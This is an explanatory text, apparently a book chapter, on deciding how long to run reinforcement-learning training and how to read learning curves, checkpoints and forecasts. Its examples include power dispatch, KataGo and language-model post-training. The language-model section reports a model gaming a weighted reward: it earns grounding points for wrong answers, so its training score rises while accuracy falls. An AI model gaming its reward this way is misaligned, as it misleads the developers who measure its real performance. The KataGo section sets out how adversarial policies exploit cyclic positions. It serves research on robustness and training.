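The state of the network can help tell these cases apart. Moalla and colleagues recommend monitoring the representation during training. In their runs, the inputs to the last hidden layer's units grew steadily long before performance collapsed. If the number of dead units is high and rising while the representation's rank falls, waiting for a recovery probably wastes computing time.

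The developer can still use the checkpoint with the highest test score, but it may be a poor starting point for more training because the representation deteriorates before the return does. For repairing a weak region, an earlier checkpoint or a new run with one of the remedies may be better. None of these studies directly compared the two.

### Power dispatch: 50, 100 or 150 episodes

A policy can also get slightly worse without collapsing. In *Evaluation of Look-ahead Economic Dispatch Using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) trained agents to set the output of power stations on a small test grid with one transmission line out of service. They tested the agents in 123 scenarios, which combined three line failures with 41 levels of demand between 80% and 120% of the training level. The table shows results after three lengths of training. Lower values are better except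 in the last row.

| Measure | 50 episodes | 100 episodes | 150 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost compared with a conventional optimiser | 11.0% | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| Total size of limit violations | 545,763% | 505,855% | 587,843% |
| Largest single violation | 13.2% | 12.9% | 12.7% |
| Share of limits violated | 0.035% | 0.033% | 0.038% |
| Share of time slots with a violation | 0.33% | 0.31% | 0.33% |
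| Scenarios without any violation | 84.6% | 82.9% | 81.3% |

The total is so large because it sums the relative violations over all scenarios, times and limits. On this measure, the agent trained for 100 episodes did 7% better than the one trained for 50 and 14% better than the one trained for 150. It also violated the fewest limits and had violations in the fewest time slots. Yu and colleagues recommend 100 episodes, and suggest that the agent trained for 150 had adapted too closely to its training conditions.

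But the best length of training depends on the measure. The agent trained for 50 episodes had the lowest cost and completed the most scenarios without a violation, while the one trained for 150 had the smallest maximum violation. A grid operator who must avoid all violations might prefer the shortest training.

The differences are also small, since the shares in the last row correspond to 104, 102 and 100 of 123 scenarios. Yu and colleagues report only one agent for each length of training, so chance differences between runs could explain the whole pattern. The study illustrates the value of testing several lengths of training on several measures, but it is weak evidence that 100 episodes is the best length, even for this grid.

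### Go: superhuman play with a lasting weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The size of the search is measured in *visits*. Tseng, McLean and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

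In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and could still beat it at 10 million. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won all 1,000 games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs.

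The adversary wins by exploiting one kind of position. It places a group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a closed ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but keeps rating its position as safe until it is too late. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman Go programs.

### Why playing strength didn't reveal the weakness

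In self-play, every game has one winner and one loser, so a program's average result against itself is always 50%, however well it plays. Developers have to measure progress against earlier versions or other programs instead. The cyclic attack works against several other strong programs, so matches between these programs are unlikely to expose the weakness.

The weakness also has little effect on ordinary games. Suppose a dangerous ring appears in one game out of 1,000 and KataGo always loses that game. Removing the weakness would improve its win rate by 0.1 percentage points at most. An attacker that steers every game towards such a ring makes these positions 1,000 times as common, even though KataGo's policy is unchanged.

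The network also gets little training on positions it rarely visits. KataGo's developer suggested in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* that a simple way of judging how close a group is to capture works in more than 99.9% of cases. Training then rewards the network little for learning the more complicated calculation that rings require. Self-play may make this worse, because both players use the same network. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe, the opponent is unlikely to attack it, and the program seldom suffers a loss that would correct the error.

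The developer also suspected that the weakness came from the type of network, which processes the board through small local patterns. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker, so the original type of network can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining explanation, but they didn't test a program trained without it.

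### Whether more or different training repaired it

Years of ordinary self-play had not removed the weakness, but changing the starting positions of a small share of games largely stopped the original attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting some self-play games from positions with cyclic groups, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. Within about two months, KataGo's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. By May 2023, a KataGo network playing without search beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

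But when researchers continued to train attackers against the improved networks, they found new ways to win. The table shows the results, including those from two other defences:

| System under attack | Type of attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
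| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% of the computing used to train KataGo. The rates for different networks come from different attackers, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean the later network was weaker.

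More search made some attacks less effective. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI, the cyclic attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when the network used 4,096 visits, but only 27% when it used 65,536. KataGo's developer then added positions from this attack and the gift attack to the training games. The May 2024 network had more than twice as much training on positions from attacks as the May 2023 network, but it still lost most of its games to another cyclic attack.

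The nine rounds of attack and defence are the clearest test of whether the process would eventually cover every variant. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the improved version. KataGo played the attacker in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest. It soon beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, so, judging by its learning curve, it had finished learning each defence.

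The separately trained attacker served as a held-out evaluation because it had never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. Training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The defence had made attacks harder, but KataGo had not learned to handle cyclic groups in general, whereas a human player finds all the variants about equally easy to defend against.

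Tseng and colleagues propose training against a much larger variety of attacks. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, so this would require more efficient ways to find them. They also suggest training methods that use a more varied set of opponents. No experiment on KataGo supports either proposal yet.

### Extending a run when one region is weak

The developer can start by testing the weak region separately at several checkpoints and checking how often training episodes reach it. If the agent sometimes succeeds there and its score is still rising, as with the maze shortcut, a longer run is reasonable. The run should still have a limit, and the developer should keep testing the other regions in case the policy begins to decline.

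When the agent rarely reaches the region, starting some episodes there can provide the same practice with much less training. If the region appears in 0.1% of episodes, another million episodes would provide about 1,000 examples. Starting 1% of episodes there would provide the same number in about 100,000 episodes, with 99% of the practice still going to the rest of the task. The Racetrack experiments redirected practice in a similar way, but this helped little where the agent couldn't yet succeed at all.

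As with the Super Mario Bros. tests, good results on the examples used in training are weak evidence that a weakness has been fixed. KataGo's defences looked successful until researchers tried attacks it hadn't been trained against, so the developer should test the agent on variants kept out of training to judge whether the extra training has worked.

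## Language models: training score, held-out accuracy and when to stop

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks where a program can check the result, such as solving mathematics problems, writing code or answering questions with a search tool. The prompt is the starting state, the model's answer is the episode, and the checker's score is the return. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, repeats these steps:

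1. Sample a group of answers to each prompt, typically 8 or 16.
2. Score each answer with the checker, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compare each score with the group's average.
4. Adjust the network so that better-than-average answers become more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives each answer i an advantage Aᵢ, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write as

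Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + ε)

where rᵢ is the answer's score and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every word of an answer shares the same advantage. As *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) points out, training therefore reinforces a flawed step if the final answer happens to be right.

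Prompts, topics and difficulty levels play the part of regions here, and the learning curve averages over all of them.

### A higher training score with lower accuracy

In one of the runs that Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes, the training score rose while the model was getting worse at its main task. The book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, covers training on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs). In this run, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward was a weighted sum:

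reward = correctness + a × grounding − penalties

Correctness measured how closely the answer matched the right one, and grounding measured how much of the answer appeared in the retrieved passages. The penalties discouraged excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

Around step 500, the model answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the limit on answer length, suspecting it was the cause, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

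This happened because the model earned points for grounding even when its answer was wrong. Suppose the weight on grounding, a, is 0.3 and the penalties are equal. A policy that is right 27% of the time with an average grounding of 0.40 earns 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.39. A policy that is right 20% of the time with an average grounding of 0.88 earns 0.46, so training favours it.

Verma fixed this by multiplying the additional terms by a factor that depends on correctness F:

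reward = F + F × σ(F) × (a × grounding − penalties)

where σ(F) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)). A completely wrong answer now earns nothing for grounding. In the example, the more accurate policy earns 0.29 and the other 0.24, which restores the right order. The fix needs a model that is at least sometimes partly right. If F is almost always zero, the factor removes the additional rewards along with the incentive to exploit them.

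### When every answer gets the same score

If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happened often when Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. On about 70% of the steps, both the reward and the loss, the quantity that training minimises, were exactly zero. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the average reward on the remaining steps was 0.48 and that the model was learning from them.

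For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that eight attempts all score the same is

p^8 + (1 − p)^8

This is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The model therefore learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty, and it can train on a very hard problem many times without learning anything from it.

A reward curve can flatten because the model has mastered most of the problems or because it can't solve the ones that remain. To tell these cases apart, Verma recommends recording the share of groups with identical scores and treating a high share as a sign that the data or the reward needs to change. But a model that solves every problem 95% of the time is nearly finished, and about two thirds of its groups would still have identical scores. Counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately is safer, and Verma does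 this when checking whether a dataset suits a model.

Developers can also remove prompts the model can no longer learn from. Before training models to understand implied meanings, *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discarded prompts that the model always answered correctly. It kept those the model always got wrong, since the model might start to succeed on them later. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped each prompt once the model's success rate on it reached 90%, which raised the level that performance was approaching. Dropping easy prompts lowers the average training score even though the model hasn't changed, as extra starts in weak cells did in Racetrack. The training score also won't show whether the model later forgets how to solve a dropped problem.

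### Why long problems can stay flat

The success rate on long problems can stay near zero for a long time because a single mistake can spoil the whole answer. If a problem requires L steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability q^L. At q = 0.5, that probability is about 3% for five steps and about one in a million for 20.

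*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a model that must apply a series of operations in the right order and is rewarded only for the correct final result. The paper proves that when the series is longer than a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, so the model has almost nothing to learn from.

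Shorter problems can help the model past this barrier. If practice on five-step problems raises q to 0.9, the model solves 35% of ten-step problems and 12% of 20-step ones, and can start learning from those. But if the next problems have 100 steps, it solves only about one in 38,000. It then has to keep improving on the five-step problems until q is much higher, and it learns less from them as it masters them.

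Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for mixtures of lengths. The model makes steady progress if each length is only a modest multiple of the one before, but goes through long plateaus followed by sudden jumps if the gaps are large. When they trained models to multiply numbers, a gradual range of lengths likewise led to steady progress from short numbers to long ones. With large gaps, performance on the longer numbers stayed flat for long periods before jumping, and in some cases the plateau persisted.

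The proofs are for a simplified one-layer network that can already perform each operation and only has to learn which one comes next. They explain why plateaus occur but can't be used to predict how long one will last in a large model. To judge that, a developer can plot success separately for each problem length. If short problems are nearly solved and long ones are still at zero, adding problems of intermediate length is more promising than waiting.

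### Does ability improve before the score?

By the same arithmetic, a model can improve without a visible change in its score. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the success rate on 20-step problems is still only 0.08%. Verma reports that training scores and held-out accuracy both lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 training steps, and attributes the lag to the model reorganising its behaviour before more of its answers are correct.

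In Verma's example, a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose from 1.2% at the start to 5.0% after ten steps and 29.7% after 20. Stopping the run after a few flat steps would have missed the improvement. But accuracy rose sharply within 20 steps, so this run isn't evidence of a lag of 50 steps or more.

The lag is also hard to measure because there is no separate measure of the model's "real ability". Verma shifts the training curve against the held-out curve and looks for the shift with the highest correlation. This measures the delay between two scores, not between a score and ability. Also, any two steadily rising curves correlate strongly over a wide range of shifts. Verma presents the figure as an observation from these runs and advises developers to measure the lag in their own.

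Whatever the exact number, a flat learning curve over ten steps is a poor reason to stop training, especially if answers in the same group still get different scores and the developer has saved earlier checkpoints.

### How many test questions are enough?

A small held-out test can easily favour the wrong checkpoint. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

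1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.5, this gives:

| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Verma at first chose checkpoints of the search model by testing them on about 36 questions from each dataset. The checkpoint at step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, which has general-knowledge questions, and 41.7% on Natural Questions, which come from real web searches. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

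Chance alone could explain such a drop. A model with a true accuracy of 55.6% has about a 12% probability of answering at least 24 of 36 questions (66.7%) correctly. If a developer tested ten equally good checkpoints on separate sets of 36 questions, at least one would score that high about 72% of the time. The developer can therefore end up choosing a checkpoint by luck, as can happen with robot policies.

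Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing checkpoints. This is too few to reliably detect a 5-point difference between two checkpoints tested on separate questions, because both scores contain error and the margin of error for their difference is about 6.2 points. Testing both checkpoints on the same questions usually reduces this margin. If one checkpoint is right and the other wrong on only 60 of the 500 questions, the margin is about 3 points.

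Using more test questions doesn't correct for differences in how the test was run. Two later evaluations of Verma's best search model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. The choice of questions can't explain a gap this large. Verma lists several possible causes, including different data files, search-tool descriptions and ways of extracting the answer, but hasn't identified which one is responsible. The same version of the model came first in both evaluations, so the ranking is more trustworthy than either average.

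A large test also measures only one training run. To show that a longer schedule is better in general, the developer has to repeat both schedules with different random seeds. Verma's formula for the number of runs per schedule is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s² / Δ²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The first two numbers correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With s = 5 points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 16 runs of each schedule, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99. A single pair of runs can help decide which checkpoint to keep, but not how long to train next time.

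### The choice of measure can change the winner

Even a precise test can favour different checkpoints depending on how the model answers. Verma compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination:

| Way of answering | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely word at each step, without extended reasoning | 10.0% | 26.7% |
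| With extended reasoning | 45.8% | 22.2% |

A developer would keep the trained model based on the first measure but discard it based on the second. The exam has only 30 problems, so the figures are uncertain, but Verma averaged several runs for the result with extended reasoning and considers the drop real. The second measure is the relevant one because people would normally use this model with extended reasoning.

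The rule for comparing runs can matter just as much. In another experiment, Verma compared several methods for stabilising the training of a large model. COMBO had the highest held-out accuracy at step 40. When Verma compared the highest training reward within 100 steps, GSPO ranked first and COMBO fourth. COMBO never completed the 100 steps, so the second rule put it at a disadvantage. A developer planning a 100-step run would want to know which method would have had the highest held-out accuracy at the end, and neither result shows that.

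Another choice is whether to count only the first answer or to allow several attempts. *Pass@N* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts, and it is calculated as

Pass@N = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the success rate on one problem. Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the success rates from 50% and 1% to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 25.5% to 45%. But Pass@1024 drops from nearly 100% to 50%, because the model has completely lost the ability to solve the second problem. With many attempts, Pass@N is therefore a good way to detect lost ability on hard problems.

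Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two language models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training most often raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that one of the original models rarely solved, training raised both that model's Pass@1, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its Pass@1024, from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in Pass@1024 on a coding test. A developer therefore can't tell from a rising Pass@1 curve whether the model is losing its occasional successes on hard problems.

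### Held-out scores that peak and then decline

A run can go on too long even when the held-out test closely matches the training tasks. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), Wu, Qiang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair machine-learning programs in which another model had planted bugs. In every run, the model first learned to imitate successful repairs. It then trained by reinforcement learning on easy tasks (one to five altered blocks of code), on hard tasks (30 to 34), or on easy, medium and hard tasks in succession.

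During training, the researchers tested each run on held-out tasks of the same difficulty as its current training tasks. All three scores eventually declined. The easy-only run got worse when the researchers extended it by 50 steps beyond step 150, and the hard-only run dropped sharply after step 400. The mixed run declined after step 72 of its hard stage, or 316 steps in total. The runs also differed in their starting models and some training settings, and their held-out scores aren't comparable, so these results don't establish that hard tasks always need longer training.

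Wu and colleagues describe the declines as overfitting. This is plausible because the mixed run used only 40 programs, with new bugs at each stage. At ten tasks per training step, each program would have appeared about 79 times by the best checkpoint. With so few programs, a model can learn details that don't help on others. But each decline comes from a single run, so other causes are possible.

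The researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest held-out score from each run and tested it on a separate benchmark. The table shows how many of 22 programs each model fully repaired:

| Training | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Easy tasks | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard tasks | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Easy, medium and hard tasks | 16 | 5 | 4 |

The best checkpoint for hard tasks was thus a poor choice for programs with one bug. It fixed the planted bug in 59% of them, but a full repair also required the whole program to run properly and recover its original performance. With 22 programs per column, many of the differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence for mixed training comes from 300 real software issues in SWE-bench Lite, where the mixed-training model resolved 33.0%, compared with 24.3% for the original model, 22.0% for the hard-only model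 and 17.0% for the easy-only model.

In the mixed run, a shorter episode limit, rather than forgetting, also caused a temporary dip in reward. After 20 steps of the hard stage, the researchers reduced the limit on each episode from 80 turns to 60. The share of episodes that ran out of turns rose from 42% to 81%, and reward briefly fell. The model then learned to finish sooner, and its held-out score rose from 0.44 to 0.63 at the selected checkpoint. A developer who mistook the dip for a collapse would have stopped training too early.

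### Forecasting the rest of the curve

The work of Khatri and colleagues is the strongest argument for taking learning curves seriously. They found that performance on held-out problems often follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, closely enough to predict the second half of a run from the first. Their formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the computing used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

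The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 answers per problem. They left about the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fits because including them made the fits less stable. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance up to 100,000. A forecast for a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, was also accurate.

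Such a forecast can help a developer decide whether more training is worthwhile. Suppose R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours. The predicted success rate is 58.2% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 59.5% at 100,000, so doubling the compute would add 1.3 percentage points. The developer might reasonably stop at 50,000 GPU-hours.

The forecast in this example must also be precise, because the predicted gain is small. Khatri and colleagues repeated one training method three times and estimated a margin of 2 points in either direction for the ceiling, which is more than the predicted gain. That margin reflects differences between runs, so a forecast for one particular run could be more accurate, but a ceiling estimated from one run is an imprecise guide to the ceiling of the next.

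Forecasts are also useful for runs that start slowly. Larger batches of prompts and longer answers slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling, so a developer who compared methods early in training would have chosen the wrong ones. A curve can also flatten before the model reaches its own limit. In one setup, small numerical differences between the program that generated answers and the one that updated the model held the estimated ceiling at 0.52. More precise arithmetic in the final layer raised it to 0.61.

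The formula can't predict the declines in the BuggyMLE runs, because a sigmoid with A above R₀ only rises. It works for stable training methods, but some of the methods that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable in longer runs. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, performance on other tests stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising. Following the forecast would have prolonged training with no benefit on those tests.

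In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the computing. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less reliable for coding and planning. Individual tests were less predictable than their average.

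They compared the sigmoid with a simpler formula in which performance rises by the same amount each time computing doubles:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

where b sets the rate of improvement and C_ref is a reference amount of computing. The two formulas often fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, but they give opposite advice about a longer run, since only the sigmoid levels off. The mathematics run turned out to follow the simpler formula more closely, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. The early results alone couldn't show whether a plateau was near.

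A developer interested in particular kinds of task can fit a separate curve to each. Khatri and colleagues did this for mathematics and programming in a run that trained on both, and both forecasts were accurate. But each curve needs enough test questions. Dividing 1,000 questions among 20 topics leaves 50 per topic, with a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so accuracy on a topic could fall considerably before the decline was clear from its curve.
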